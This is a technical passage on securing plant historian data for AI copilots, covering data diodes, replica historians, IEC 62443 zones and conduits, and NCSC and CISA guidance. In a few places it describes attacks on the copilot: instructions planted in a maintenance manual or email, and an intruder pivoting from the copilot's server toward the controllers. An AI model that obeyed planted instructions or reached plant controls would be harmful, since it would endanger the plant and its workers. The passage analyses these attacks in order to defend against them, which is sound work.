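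Some changes in plant readings never reach the historian or its replica. AVEVA explains that its interface programs ignore a new value if it is within a set distance, called the deadband, of the last value they reported. *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance* (Bregenzer, 2023) gives an example with a deadband of 0.1 on a scale of 100. With that setting, a temperature that wavers by 0.05 degrees looks constant in both the historian and the replica.

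### A question the replica cannot answer

On Wednesday morning, the engineer asks why the furnace burned more fuel on Tuesday night. The cause was an air damper that had stuck open and let in too much cold air. The plant's historian recorded the damper's position, but nobody included that tag in the export, so the replica has only the fuel flow and the oil temperatures.

The copilot cannot query the original historian. It may report that it has no data on the air supply, which is correct and useful. It may also build an explanation from the tags it has, such as that the oil entered the furnace slightly colder than usual. That answer could cite real data and still be wrong. A search that finds no damper tag is ambiguous, because the tag may not exist, may exist only in the original historian, or may be too new for the last table refresh. A list of every tag in the plant, kept outside the plant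 network with the unexported tags marked, would let the copilot name the missing data and the person to ask.

Plants leave tags out of the replicated historian for several reasons. Waterfall Security describes a European pharmaceutical manufacturer that exported only tags it considered safe to share and kept recipes and formulas in the control system's historian. Even the names of such tags might reveal confidential information. Price is another reason. Owl Cyber Defense sells its OPC UA software in tiers by number of tags, and the smallest tier stops at 2,000. Often, a tag is missing because nobody foresaw a question that would require it.

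To get the answer, the engineer has to call the plant. Someone there adds the damper to the export filter, and the new tag crosses with the next table refresh, which may take up to two hours. With OPSWAT's software, that person can then select the tag and a start and end time, and send out Tuesday's values. This works only because the inside historian kept those values, which would have been lost if the damper's position had existed only in the controller's memory.

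Over a two-way connection, the copilot could have found the damper reading in seconds by querying the plant's historian, but the diode is there to block such requests. A plant can reduce the problem by exporting every tag that isn't secret, since it can't know in advance what people will ask.

### When the link goes down

Someone unplugs the gateway's fibre at 18:00 on Friday, and nobody notices until 02:00 on Saturday. The inside historian records normally throughout. The replica receives nothing new but keeps answering queries with the data it has.

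Historians joined by an ordinary network recover from an outage without help. AVEVA's *Replication Run-time Operations* describes software that keeps collecting data during an outage and sends it to the next historian once communication returns. GE has a collector that enters a recovery mode when its connection to the source comes back. Both products can detect a lost connection, but an agent behind a diode cannot, so either it resends recent history whether or not the outside historian needs it, or a person inside specifies what to send.

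OPSWAT's agent rereads a set window of the inside historian's data, from half an hour to a week long, at a maximum rate that can be set between 1,000 and 20,000 values a second. If the plant produces 1,000 values a second, an eight-hour outage leaves a gap of 28.8 million. Resending those values takes 24 minutes at the highest setting and eight hours, as long as the outage, at the lowest. If the outage lasts ten days, a one-week window leaves the first three days empty until someone fills them by hand.

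A gateway can resend only data that is still stored inside the plant. If it copies live OPC values with no historian behind it, it can resend only what it has buffered. genua's *Highly Secure Industrial Monitoring* objects that even repeated transfers over a purely optical diode cannot guarantee complete receipt. genua sells a rival design that separates the two sides with software. The objection is correct, but a plant can check outside the gateway whether the replica is complete. For example, the inside agent could send a daily count of the values stored for each tag, and a program outside could compare it with the replica.

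OPSWAT also advertises "bilateral" support, which lets its gateway receive replies for historians and SQL databases. Replies could confirm delivery, which would help the software fill gaps by itself. They would also create a path back into the plant, and operators would have to trust whatever limits the replies' contents.

Resending data to the replica can change the answers to questions about past events. A copilot may count two pump trips when asked on Saturday morning, before the resend, and five when asked the same question that afternoon. The software can prevent confusion by stating the time up to which the replica is complete.

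### Telling a stale value from a steady one

At 15:00, the replica shows a furnace temperature of 362.0 °C with a timestamp of 14:12. Either the temperature has hardly changed since then or the data stopped arriving.

An interface program that uses a deadband normally also has a time limit, called ExcMax in AVEVA's software, after which it reports a value even if nothing has changed. In Bregenzer's example, the limit is 600 seconds, so even a steady tag should have a new timestamp at least every ten minutes. A timestamp that is 48 minutes old is therefore a first clue that there is a break somewhere.

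A recent timestamp does not prove that the value was recently read from the controller. According to AVEVA's *How does the interface handle ExcMax for advise points?*, when a tag's values come by subscription from an OPC server and no new value arrives within the ExcMax time limit, the interface sends the old value again with a new timestamp. AVEVA's *PI Interface for OPC DA* states that this repeated value "does not represent a real interaction with the OPC server". If the server lost contact with the controller at 14:12 and did not report it, the replica at 15:00 could still show an old reading of 362.0 °C, stamped 14:52.

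AVEVA advises users who need true readings to have the interface poll for values or to set the time limit to zero, which turns off the repeats. Without the repeats, a working tag whose value doesn't change keeps an old timestamp, so the copilot again can't distinguish it from a failed one.

Compression adds to the difficulty because a historian usually stores fewer values than it receives. Rockwell Automation's *Historian Point Type parameters* recommends storing an unchanged value about once per shift, for example every eight hours. In Bregenzer's example, an on/off status tag scanned every second produced 172,800 stored values in 48 hours without compression and 15 with it. A copilot that reads the archive instead of the separate record of latest values will often see timestamps several hours old on tags that are working normally.

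A heartbeat tag solves most of this problem. An engineer programs a counter in the furnace controller to increase every second and exports it by the same route as the temperature. If the newest count in the replica is a few seconds old, the path from controller to replica is working, and 362.0 °C is a steady value. If the counter stopped at 14:12, users outside the plant network can't tell what the temperature was after that.

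The heartbeat has to originate upstream of every component it is meant to check. OPSWAT's software can write statistics about itself into tags, every 60 seconds by default, but these show only that the copying software is running, not whether the controller is. Even a counter in the controller does not detect a sensor that has frozen at 362.0 °C. A status code sometimes does, if the sensor or controller can recognise the fault.

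Status codes can also mark a failed link. Cogent DataHub's *How to connect OPC UA through a data diode* shows a setting that labels every value on the receiving side "Not Connected" when the connection drops. The label helps only if it reaches the end user. IEN Europe's *Isolate OT and IT. Keep Data Flowing*, which also promotes DataHub, warns that when a plant chains MQTT servers through a DMZ, delivery guarantees do not carry over from one link to the next. A copilot may have a working connection to the DMZ server even though that server has received nothing for hours.

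The calculated age of a reading also depends on two clocks, one inside the plant and one outside. Network time services normally need replies, which the diode blocks, so the plant can't set its clocks from an outside server and needs its own time source, such as a satellite receiver. If the plant's clock is three minutes slow, every reading will look three minutes older than it is.

Ordinary software should make these checks before the language model receives the data. The query tool can return the value with its timestamp, status and the age of the heartbeat.

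### Three ways to build the DMZ

NIST warns that because the DMZ connects to outside networks, attackers may use its services to reach the control network. The designs below differ mainly in what an intruder can do after taking over the replica.

A replica of the plant's historian sits in the DMZ between two firewalls. The outer firewall lets business users query the replica, and the inner one lets data through to it from the plant's historian. The link between the historians is two-way, so they fill gaps in the data automatically. If the replica fetches its data, the inner firewall has to admit requests from the DMZ. An intruder on the replica can then send requests under the same rule, using the replica's stored password. A flaw in the inner firewall, or a stolen administrator's password, gives the intruder access to the rest of the control network.

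When a diode feeds the replica, it takes the place of the inner firewall. An intruder who controlled the replica, the outside agent, the outer firewall and every office computer would still have to change the hardware at the diode or find another connection to send a signal into the control network. Ginter claims protection from online attack only where the gateway is the sole online connection between the control network and any external one. A supplier's remote-support line would break that condition.

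**Outbound-only connections.** A program in the plant opens a connection to a server in the DMZ, and the firewall rejects every connection that starts outside. Engineering Update's *Secure Data Access For Industrial AI* promotes this design for feeding plant data to AI services, using Cogent DataHub. The design removes the open ports that an attacker could scan for. But replies come back through the open connection, so an intruder who controls the DMZ server can wait for the plant to connect and then send a malicious reply.

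DataHub has a "diode mode" that discards all inbound application data. Automation World concedes that an attacker who controls the receiver might still target the encryption software on the plant's side, which has to process incoming messages to keep the connection working. This attack requires both control of the DMZ server and a flaw in the plant's software, so it is much harder than misusing a firewall rule, but it could still be done remotely.

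ITER's engineers built something between a diode and an outbound connection. Their control software, EPICS, used a two-way gateway to structure its network, and a 2020 security audit identified that gateway as a risk for exporting live data. The engineers wrote an "EPICS diode" that converts the two-way traffic to a one-way UDP stream and back again, "at expense of some features". The program needs no replies, so the plant can block them all. In the first design, the direction depended on software and network rules, with room for a hardware diode in the middle. Stepanov, Lobes and colleagues (2026) report in *EPICS Diode* that they tested the program with a hardware diode in 2025 and have published the software.

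| Design | How gaps get filled | What reopens a path inward |
|---|---|---|
| Two firewalls and a replica | Automatically after reconnection | Takeover of the replica, if the inner firewall admits its requests; a flaw or wrong rule in that firewall |
| Diode feeding a replica | By blind or manual resending from inside | A physical change at the diode, or a second connection around it |
| Outbound-only TCP connection | Automatically, if the software uses the replies | Takeover of the DMZ server, plus a flaw in the plant's program |
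| One-way UDP stream without a diode | By blind or manual resending from inside | A changed or faulty network rule |

### The pattern recommended in January 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* on 15 January 2026. It advises plants to keep industrial protocols such as Modbus within isolated parts of the control network. To share operational data, a plant should replicate its historian to another one in the DMZ through "a unidirectional, secure transfer mechanism". Business systems then query the DMZ historian over an HTTP-based interface with strong authentication and do not access OT systems directly.

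The advice does not require a diode. The agencies say the simplest form of one-way flow is a one-way protocol such as UDP combined with network rules, and suggest that high-threat or high-risk sites consider hardware. They also recommend that every connection with the control network start from inside it. An outbound-only TCP link follows this recommendation but arguably falls short of the historian pattern, because replies come back through it. The principles are all goals, not minimum requirements, so a plant with two well-managed firewalls does not breach them.

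In this pattern, the copilot's tools connect to the DMZ historian's interface. If they include a write tool by mistake, a write changes the replica, not the furnace. Everyone else who reads the replica would then see a false value, so the copilot's account there should still be read-only.

Replicating the historian through a hardware data diode has a further advantage during an attack. A site that suspects an intrusion may cut its outside connections, which would also stop the replica's data if it travels through a firewall or an outbound-only link. NCSC notes that a site with data diodes may be able to keep sending telemetry and logs while it isolates everything else, with temporary extra checks that the incoming values fall within expected ranges. Engineers outside could then follow the furnace through the copilot while their other connections to the plant were down.

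## Zones and conduits under IEC 62443

NCSC and its partners set goals and let each plant decide which connections to protect with hardware. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, contains a method for making that decision. The International Society of Automation (ISA) wrote most of the series and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it, according to *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2024), a guide from the network equipment maker Cisco.

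Two parts of the series matter for AI access. Part 3-2 (current edition IEC (2020)) covers dividing a plant into zones and conduits, assessing the risk to each one and setting its target security level. Part 3-3 lists the technical requirements for each level. As of May 2026 it was still in its first edition, IEC (2013), with corrections from April 2014, and IEC expected to keep the text stable until 2027. According to a note in IEC (2025), a guide to internet-connected industrial devices, the drafting committee is revising parts of the series to account for new technology. Both parts predate plant copilots, so an owner has to fit the AI into categories meant for other equipment.

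### Dividing a plant and rating the risk

The owner first draws a boundary around the "system under consideration", meaning all the equipment and software that runs the process, and marks every point where something crosses the boundary. Some crossings are easy to miss, such as NCSC's example of an unsecured radio link inside the plant that appears on no network diagram.

An initial risk assessment follows. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, this assessment sets the likelihood of a threat at one, or certain, and considers only the worst that could happen if an attacker took over each asset. This makes it quick, and the owner can use the results to see where to look more closely.

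The owner then groups equipment that needs the same protection into zones. The owner can judge what protection equipment needs by how critical it is, what it does, where it is, what access it needs and who is responsible for it. Control equipment must be in different zones from business systems. The owner should also create separate zones for safety systems, wireless devices, devices that connect only occasionally (such as maintenance laptops) and devices that connect through outside networks. An owner who can't separate the safety systems must treat the whole zone containing them as a safety zone.

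Conduits are the communication channels between zones. Cisco includes physical and "process based" channels, so a technician who carries files from the office to the control room on a USB stick is using a conduit. An owner who lists only the network links will miss that conduit.

If the worst case is more than the owner will tolerate, the owner has to do a detailed assessment. For each zone and conduit, the owner lists the threats and known weaknesses, scores how severe and how likely each attack would be without countermeasures, and uses those scores to set a target security level. The owner then scores each attack again with the existing countermeasures in place. If the remaining risk is still too high, the owner has to add countermeasures, transfer the risk (to an insurer, for example) or formally accept it.

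The results of the risk assessment go into a written specification, with a drawing that assigns every device to a zone or a conduit. The managers responsible for the process have to approve the specification. Outside specialists often run these assessments, but they have no authority to accept a risk on the plant's behalf.

The owner chooses the scoring scale and sets the limit of tolerable risk. Two companies with identical plants can therefore both follow part 3-2 correctly and disagree about whether they need a diode.

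### Security levels

A security level (SL) describes the attacker that a zone or conduit should withstand. In Cisco's summary, level 0 has no requirements, and level 1 protects against casual or accidental events, such as an employee plugging a cable into the wrong socket. Level 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, specific skills, and moderate resources and motivation. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and skills as level 3 but extensive resources and high motivation. US nuclear plants number their security levels on an unrelated scale.

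A single security level per zone is often too crude. Part 3-3 has seven groups of requirements: identification of users, control of what they may do, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. The owner can set a target level for each group and write the seven levels as a vector, as described in an annex of IEC (2013). A control zone with the vector {2 2 3 1 3 2 3} needs level 3 for integrity, restricted data flow and availability, but only level 1 for confidentiality, because a leaked valve position does little harm.

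The owner then has to match the targets to equipment. Part 3-3 rates a system's capability, and ISA (2020), ISA's edition of part 3-2, pairs each target level (SL-T) with the capability level (SL-C) of the same number. If a controller can't reach the target, which is common with old ones, the owner may compensate with another measure, such as a stricter control on the conduit leading to the controller.

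### Requirements on data flow

Restricted data flow is the group most relevant to read-only AI. The table shows the lowest level at which each requirement in the group applies. Each requirement also applies at all higher levels.

| Requirement | Applies from level |
|---|---|
| Separate control networks from other networks, at least logically | 1 |
| Monitor and control traffic at every zone boundary | 1 |
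| Block email, chat and similar messages from outside | 1 |
| Be able to separate data, applications and services by criticality | 1 |
| Separate control networks from others physically, and critical control networks from the rest | 2 |
| Deny all traffic by default and allow only exceptions | 2 |
| Run the control networks' own network services without a link to other networks | 3 |
| Be able to cut all communication across the boundary ("island mode") | 3 |
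| Block all traffic across the boundary if its protection fails ("fail close") | 3 |
| Block email, chat and similar messages in both directions | 3 |
| Isolate critical control networks both logically and physically | 4 |

Logically separate networks may share cables and switches, with switch settings keeping their traffic apart. Physically separate networks have their own equipment, so a wrong setting in one switch cannot join them. *Guidelines to secure factories 2*, from the security company Trend Micro, assigns the segmentation requirements to the same levels and counts at least 100 requirements for a zone that needs level 4 in all seven groups.

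The level 3 requirement for network services means the plant can't rely on the office network for things like clock signals or logins. Island mode also requires that the plant be able to keep running with every outside link cut, which limits what an AI outside the boundary may do. If operators need a model's advice to run the furnace, they lose that advice when the links are cut. An AI that only reads a replica historian avoids this problem, because the furnace keeps running while the replica goes stale.

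Fail close requires a crashed firewall to stop traffic instead of letting it all through, but blocking the traffic must not interfere with the safety systems.

### A chemical plant in eight zones

In a hypothetical small chemical plant, a furnace heats oil, which heats a reactor. If the reactor gets too hot, it could burst and kill people. The company wants to run a copilot for its engineers and a model that looks for early signs of equipment faults, both on servers at the site.

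| Zone | Contents | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Controllers that shut the fuel valve if the temperature gets too high | 3 |
| Control | Furnace and reactor controllers, operator displays | 3 |
| Operations | Plant historian, engineering workstation | 3 |
| Maintenance | Laptops and USB sticks that staff connect from time to time | 3 |
| DMZ | Replica historian | 2 |
| AI analytics | Copilot, its query tools, fault-detection model | 2 |
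| Business | Office computers, orders, accounts | 1 (assumed) |
| Suppliers | Equipment makers' computers, connecting over the internet | 1 (assumed) |

The safety and control zones get a target security level of 3 because an attack on them could kill someone. The historian alone would not need level 3, but it shares a zone with the engineering workstation, which can reprogram the controllers. If the plant moved the workstation to a separate zone, the historian's zone could drop to level 2. Trend Micro makes a similar point about putting an engineering workstation in the same zone as the controllers. The workstation and controllers would have the same target level, but their capabilities differ so much that the plant would need different measures for each.

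The laptops get level 3 because of what they connect to. Under the principle NCSC calls "browse down", a plant should trust the device it uses for administration at least as much as the system that device manages. The last two zones are outside the system under consideration. The plant doesn't control them, so it assumes level 1 for both.

The AI copilot has its own zone because it takes questions from office staff and could read a planted instruction. If an attacker takes over its server, the conduit to the DMZ limits what the attacker can reach next.

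An AI server inside the operations zone could send messages to the engineering workstation without passing through a conduit, because the boundary requirements in part 3-3 apply between zones. An assistant such as Emerson's, which runs beside the control system, would need the same target security level as the other equipment in the zone, and the plant would also have to restrict the assistant's traffic within the zone. NCSC recommends such restrictions between individual devices, and advises plants to ensure that analytics and business systems have no direct control over OT equipment.

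This plant has no wireless devices. If it added wireless vibration sensors to feed the fault-detection model, they would need a ninth zone.

### The conduit that becomes one-way

The eight zones need eight conduits.

| No. | Conduit | What it carries | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety – control | Temperatures and trip status, for the operator displays | Two-way |
| 2 | Control – operations | Readings to the historian, new programs to the controllers | Two-way |
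| 3 | Operations – DMZ | Historian values and logs | One-way, outward |
| 4 | DMZ – AI analytics | Queries and results | Two-way |
| 5 | DMZ – business | Queries and reports | Two-way |
| 6 | AI analytics – business | Questions from staff, answers | Two-way |
| 7 | DMZ – suppliers | Queries about the equipment they maintain | Two-way |
| 8 | Maintenance – safety, control and operations | Programs and updates that staff bring in by hand | Two-way |

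Before the analysis, conduit 3 was an ordinary firewalled link. Suppose the plant scores the consequence and likelihood of each attack from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and tolerates a product of at most 5. A burst reactor scores 5 for consequence, so the plant can tolerate an attack that could cause one only if its likelihood is 1.

The attack that matters most for the AI starts on the copilot's server. The intruder moves from there to the replica historian, then through conduit 3 to the engineering workstation, and uses the workstation to raise the furnace's set point and disable the safety trip. The table shows this attack's scores with different controls on conduit 3.

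| Control on conduit 3 | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 25 |
| Firewall that admits requests from the replica | 3 | 15 |
| Firewall that allows only connections opened from inside | 2 | 10 |
| One-way UDP stream, with network rules that block replies | 2 | 10 |
| Diode | 1 | 5 |

Only the diode brings the risk down to 5. The scores are judgements, though, and another owner could argue that the UDP stream also deserves a 1, depending on how likely they think a remote attacker is to find a flaw or a wrong rule in the network equipment. If the worst outcome were a day's lost production, with a consequence score of 2, one firewall arrangement would score 6, which is nearly good enough, and the other would score 4, which is good enough. The plant could then save the cost of a diode.

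A diode on conduit 2 would also stop this attack, but engineers need that conduit to load new programs into the controllers. Once the gateway software replaces the replica's requests, the plant needs no inward traffic through conduit 3, so blocking inward traffic there would cause the least disruption. Conduit 1 could also take a diode, because trip status only has to travel out of the safety zone. That diode would protect the safety controllers even if the control zone were infected, but the operator displays would have to collect their data differently.

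The target for conduit 3 is level 3, the higher of the levels of the two zones it joins, so the diode also has to meet the requirements for that level. It meets them for inward traffic without any configuration, since it blocks everything inward and passes nothing if its laser fails. The plant still has to list what may leave and block the rest. Staff also have to be able to stop the outward stream for island mode, though they need not do so in every incident, so this requirement is compatible with NCSC's advice about keeping telemetry running over a diode.

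The diode does not protect conduit 8, through which a laptop infected in the office can bring malware into the control zone. Even if staff scan each laptop first, the plant might score that attack at 5 × 2 = 10. The plant needs other measures there, such as laptops that never leave the control area, or controllers with a physical key switch that blocks program changes. If a supplier asked for a remote connection to the engineering workstation, that connection would be a ninth conduit that bypasses the diode, and the plant would have to score the whole attack again.

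Trend Micro suggests checking the drawing for conduits that need many protocols, because one of the zones such a conduit joins is probably too large and the owner should divide it.

### Rules that require one-way links

Part 3-3 does not require a diode at any level. Its guidance on boundary protection lists unidirectional gateways as suitable devices, along with firewalls, proxies, routers and encrypted tunnels. Its guidance on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic, includes outbound-only flow as a possible defence. At level 4, an owner could isolate the critical networks with a diode or by having no connection at all. Under IEC 62443, the owner's own risk assessment can therefore call for a diode.

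Some secondary guides give a different impression of what the standard requires. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) suggests data diodes for sensitive flows at level 4 and denying traffic by default from level 1, although the standard introduces default denial at level 2. Both suggestions are sensible, but a supplier can't cite them as proof that the standard requires its product.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, went further in 2014, when it published guides that sorted industrial networks into three classes. *Strong security simplifies compliance for French operators of vital industry*, a January 2018 article in Help Net Security, summarizes their rules on links between classes. The guides allowed only one-way gateways enforced in hardware, and forbade remote access from a less critical network to a more critical one. As an exception, class 2 networks could connect to less critical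 ones through a firewall if the operator justified the connection and explained why it was safe, though ANSSI still preferred a one-way gateway. In practice, the strict rule applied to class 3, the most critical.

ANSSI has since rewritten both guides. *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025) replaces the three classes with four and links them to IEC 62443. Owners define the perimeter, divide it into zones and set a class for each according to the events they fear, much as in part 3-2. *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025) contains the measures for each class. The measures are cumulative, so a class 4 system also has to follow the recommendations for classes 1 to 3. A plant that was in class 3 under the old guides may not be in class 3 now, and its owner has to check the new rules on connections between classes instead of relying on the 2014 ones.

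The French recommendations are binding only where a regulation makes them so. ANSSI warns that the measures are not sufficient for highly critical systems, and tells owners to keep a risk register of every measure they can't apply and review it periodically. It expects complete isolation to become a "utopian concept" as business systems need more and more plant data.

If a plant thinks it needs more protection than its regulator requires, NCSC advises it to add its own controls, such as hardware flow controls.

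### From network rules to hardware

NCSC describes controls of increasing strength for conduits that stay two-way. The minimum between any two zones is a router or switch with a fixed list of the addresses and ports that may communicate. Stateful filtering also tracks connections, so a reply can pass only if it belongs to a request the rules allowed. Some industrial firewalls use deep packet inspection to drop messages by function code. They must decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, which makes them valuable targets, because an attacker who takes one over can read everything it decrypts.

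These controls determine who may communicate and what they may send. NCSC's scale for controlling the direction of traffic runs from one-way protocols with network rules up to data diodes. Its main argument for data diodes is that no wrong setting on the device or the network can accidentally make the link two-way, so they protect against mistakes as well as attacks.

NCSC also notes that a diode guarantees the direction of data but does not check its content. A plant that needs data to flow both ways across a trust boundary should consider a cross-domain solution, a set of controls designed for one particular flow, with hardware checks at the key points. NCSC calls two diodes in opposite directions, joined by software that processes whatever arrives, an "anti-pattern". Each diode works as intended, but together they make a two-way link that depends on software.

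In the example plant, conduits 4 to 7 can use firewalls, since the worst an intruder can do through them is steal or falsify copies. An owner with a smaller budget and a less dangerous process might choose the UDP stream for conduit 3 and still follow NCSC's advice.

### Firewall or diode

The firewall's main weakness on conduit 3 is that its rules can change. An engineer may open a port for a supplier and forget to close it, or write a rule meant for one server that covers the whole DMZ. These mistakes don't stop anything from working, so nobody has a reason to look for them.

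A diode's gateway software also has settings. ANSSI's *Profil de protection d'une diode industrielle et de ses guichets* (2015) sets security requirements for evaluating an industrial diode together with the gateways on its two sides. Its user roles include auditors, who can read the event logs, and a super-administrator, who has every right over the product, including creating and deleting other administrators' accounts. An administrator could mistakenly export a secret recipe or stop the export of alarms. These errors harm the data or its secrecy, but they don't let a command into the plant.

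The difference is similar for software flaws. A firewall has to process outside packets to decide whether to admit them, so some of its code is always exposed to attackers. In April 2024, Palo Alto Networks disclosed a flaw in its firewalls that attackers were already exploiting. Someone without a password could use a remote-access feature to run commands on the firewall with full administrator rights. A firewall on conduit 3 doesn't need that feature, and NCSC advises plants to switch off every service that a boundary device doesn't need. Switching them off reduces the exposed code but can't eliminate it.

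The programs on the two sides of a diode also have flaws, but if the diode has no return path, an outside attacker can reach only the flaws in the outside program. Software diodes and reprogrammable chips share the firewall's weakness, though they have less code to attack.

Firewalls therefore need regular updates, and plants are often slow to install them. Suppose a manufacturer discloses two serious flaws a year and the plant updates its firewall only during a maintenance stop every three months. Each flaw stays open for an average of 45 days, so the plant spends about 90 days a year behind a firewall with a publicly known hole. With weekly updates, the total falls to about a week. NCSC points out that plants can update boundary equipment without disrupting the control system, so weekly updates are realistic for a well-staffed plant, though they don't help with flaws that only the attacker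 knows about. A diode still blocks inward traffic equally well after ten years without updates.

AI is shortening the time that plants have to install firewall fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, and AI models have improved greatly since then. Firewall makers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers do, but a fix protects a plant only after someone installs it. A plant that updates every three months therefore gains little from faster fixes, while attackers can find and exploit its flaws sooner.

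Faster flaw-finding also undermines the definitions of the security levels. The definition of Level 2 pairs few resources and generic skills with simple means, but an AI that can write a working exploit may give such attackers sophisticated means. An owner who set a target of Level 2 in 2020, assuming that no capable attacker would target the plant, has good reason to repeat the detailed assessment.

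A firewall is easier to adapt than a diode. NCSC recommends modular boundary equipment that plants can easily reconfigure and replace as threats change, and a diode offers little of that flexibility. If the example plant later wants to run its fault-detection model on a server in the operations zone, an administrator can add a firewall rule that afternoon to let the model's updates through. With a diode, the plant would have to bring the updates in through conduit 8 or build a new conduit.

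## Where the AI runs and how anything gets back into the plant

The copilot and the fault-detection model at the example plant both run outside the boundary, so staff can update them without sending anything into the plant past the diode. Where the AI runs therefore determines both what data it can access and how much has to be sent into the plant.

### Four places for a copilot

The table compares four places to run the copilot, assuming the plant keeps the diode on conduit 3, between the operations zone and the DMZ.

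| Place | Data it has access to | Commands it could reach | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor cloud | What the plant exports and agrees to send to the supplier | Any business software that the supplier's account can use | The supplier |
| Business network | The replica historian, plus orders, email and maintenance records | Email, work orders, purchasing | The company's IT department |
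| DMZ | The replica and anything else stored there | The replica, and any files waiting there to go into the plant | IT staff and control engineers together |
| Operations or control zone | Live values, including those that nobody exports | Whatever its accounts and the zone's network allow, including set points | Control engineers or the control system's supplier |

When the AI runs in a vendor's cloud, the main concern is keeping plant data confidential, and a diode doesn't help with that. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, advises owners not to share sensitive data with externally hosted models. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. A furnace temperature reading loses most of its value within hours, but if the vendor trains a model on a year of readings,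 the model may retain patterns from them. CISA suggests a data usage policy that covers where the data resides, how it is transmitted, and how the vendor encrypts and stores it.

Some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and CISA warns that it may need an internet connection to work. In that case the device sits in the control zone while its model runs in the supplier's cloud, and the connection between them bypasses the diode in both directions. CISA advises buyers to ask whether the product can run on site or without continuous access to the cloud. A buyer who already has a diode should probably treat "no" as a reason to choose another product, or at least to disable the AI features.

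On the business network, a copilot can combine plant data with prices and maintenance records, so it can report how much last month's extra fuel cost. It also reads more text from strangers there than it would anywhere else, since anyone can email the company.

The DMZ is closer to the data, but it often holds files on their way into the plant. If the copilot's server is in the DMZ, an intruder on that server could replace a controller update waiting in a folder there, and plant staff could then carry the tampered file inside. The example plant avoids this by giving the AI its own zone, with a conduit to the DMZ that carries only queries and results.

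### A model inside the zone

Suppose a supplier offers to install the copilot in the operations zone, where it could read the air damper's position, which nobody exported. An operator asks whether the damper is stuck. The copilot sends a Modbus read request along conduit 2 to the furnace controller, which replies. A request to write a new set point would take the same route. Neither message passes through the diode, because the diode is on conduit 3 and the copilot and controllers are on the same side of it.

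An outward diode therefore does not limit what a model inside the zone can send to the controllers. The plant has to rely on account permissions, the firewall on conduit 2 and any key switches on the controllers, just as it would without a diode.

The diode stops people outside from typing instructions to this copilot, so an attacker would have to get them in beforehand, perhaps hidden in an imported maintenance manual. Ordinary malware in an isolated network has to arrive with every step of the attack, or at least the rules for choosing the steps. A language model with tools could work out some of the steps on the spot, so the lack of live contact with the attacker protects the plant less than it used to.

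Models can also run closer to the process. CISA notes that some controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. No network boundary separates these models from the equipment the controller operates. CISA recommends limiting active AI control without a human in the loop and keeping a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

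The plant could put an AI server in the control room but outside the control network, with a second outward diode sending it data from the control zone. The model would then receive live values without waiting for the replica historian. The operator would read its advice on the server's own screen and enter any change on another. The server would need its own zone and a separate connection for updates, which could come from the office because nothing on the server can reach a controller.

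### The December 2025 guidance on data flow

CISA and its partners describe predictive models as running mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. This division reflects common practice and doesn't prohibit a copilot at level 2. They give firmer advice on data flow, saying that owners should prefer "push-based or brokered architectures" that move the required data out without giving the AI persistent inbound access.

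In a push-based design, a program in the plant sends data out on its own schedule, and the AI uses whatever has arrived. In a brokered design, the plant and the AI both connect to a server between them, such as an MQTT server in the DMZ. The plant publishes readings there and the AI collects them, so the AI never opens a connection to the plant. Unless a diode feeds the broker, its link to the plant is two-way, and it can still send messages back to the plant's program.

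CISA also suggests sending features (numbers calculated from the raw data) or summaries where those are enough. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 two-byte samples a second produces about 1.7 gigabytes a day. If a program in the plant instead sends 50 four-byte numbers a minute, such as the peak and average vibration in each frequency band, the daily total is 288 kilobytes, 6,000 times less. But someone has to choose the 50 numbers in advance, and the program that calculates them is one more thing inside the boundary that needs updates.

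The guidance recommends "one-way transfer patterns" and audited staging buffers for data that must reach business networks. A staging buffer is a store, usually in the DMZ, where exported data waits before anyone uses it. At the example plant, the gateway could write each hour's values to the buffer, where a program could check them against the list of permitted tags and log what arrived and who collected it. If the copilot later gave bad advice, the log would help engineers see which data it had. Checking data in the buffer can also catch a secret recipe that someone exported by mistake, which a diode would let through.

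The phrase "one-way transfer patterns" clearly covers a diode, but a supplier could also apply it to a UDP stream or to an outbound-only connection that accepts replies. The guidance is voluntary, so nobody will rule on which of these counts. An owner who wants one-way transfer enforced by hardware should specify that in the contract.

In the same guidance, CISA recommends updating models with new plant data. When a plant changes its raw material or operating range, a model trained on the old conditions becomes less accurate, which CISA calls model drift. Updating is routine for a model that runs outside the boundary, but if the model runs inside, each retrained version has to be brought in across the boundary.

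### What still has to come in

A plant with a diode on its main outward link still needs several things from outside. The sizes below are rough illustrations.

| What comes in | Size | How often | What a check at the border can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time signal | A few bytes | Every minute or so | Almost everything, since the right answer is predictable |
| Approved set point | A few bytes | From several times an hour to never | That the value has the right form and is in range |
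| Threat signatures (patterns that identify known malware) | Tens of megabytes | Daily or weekly | That the supplier signed the file |
| Software patch | Megabytes to gigabytes | At maintenance stops | That the supplier signed the file |
| AI model | 200 MB for a fault detector, 70 GB for a mid-sized language model | Every few months | That the file is the intended one and has a valid layout |

Large, complicated files are the hardest to check. A set point is easy to check but can do harm within minutes.

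The plant can avoid some of these transfers. If it sends copies of its network traffic out through the diode, the software that searches the traffic for attacks can run outside, where its signatures can update every hour. Antivirus software on the engineering workstation still needs updates brought into the plant.

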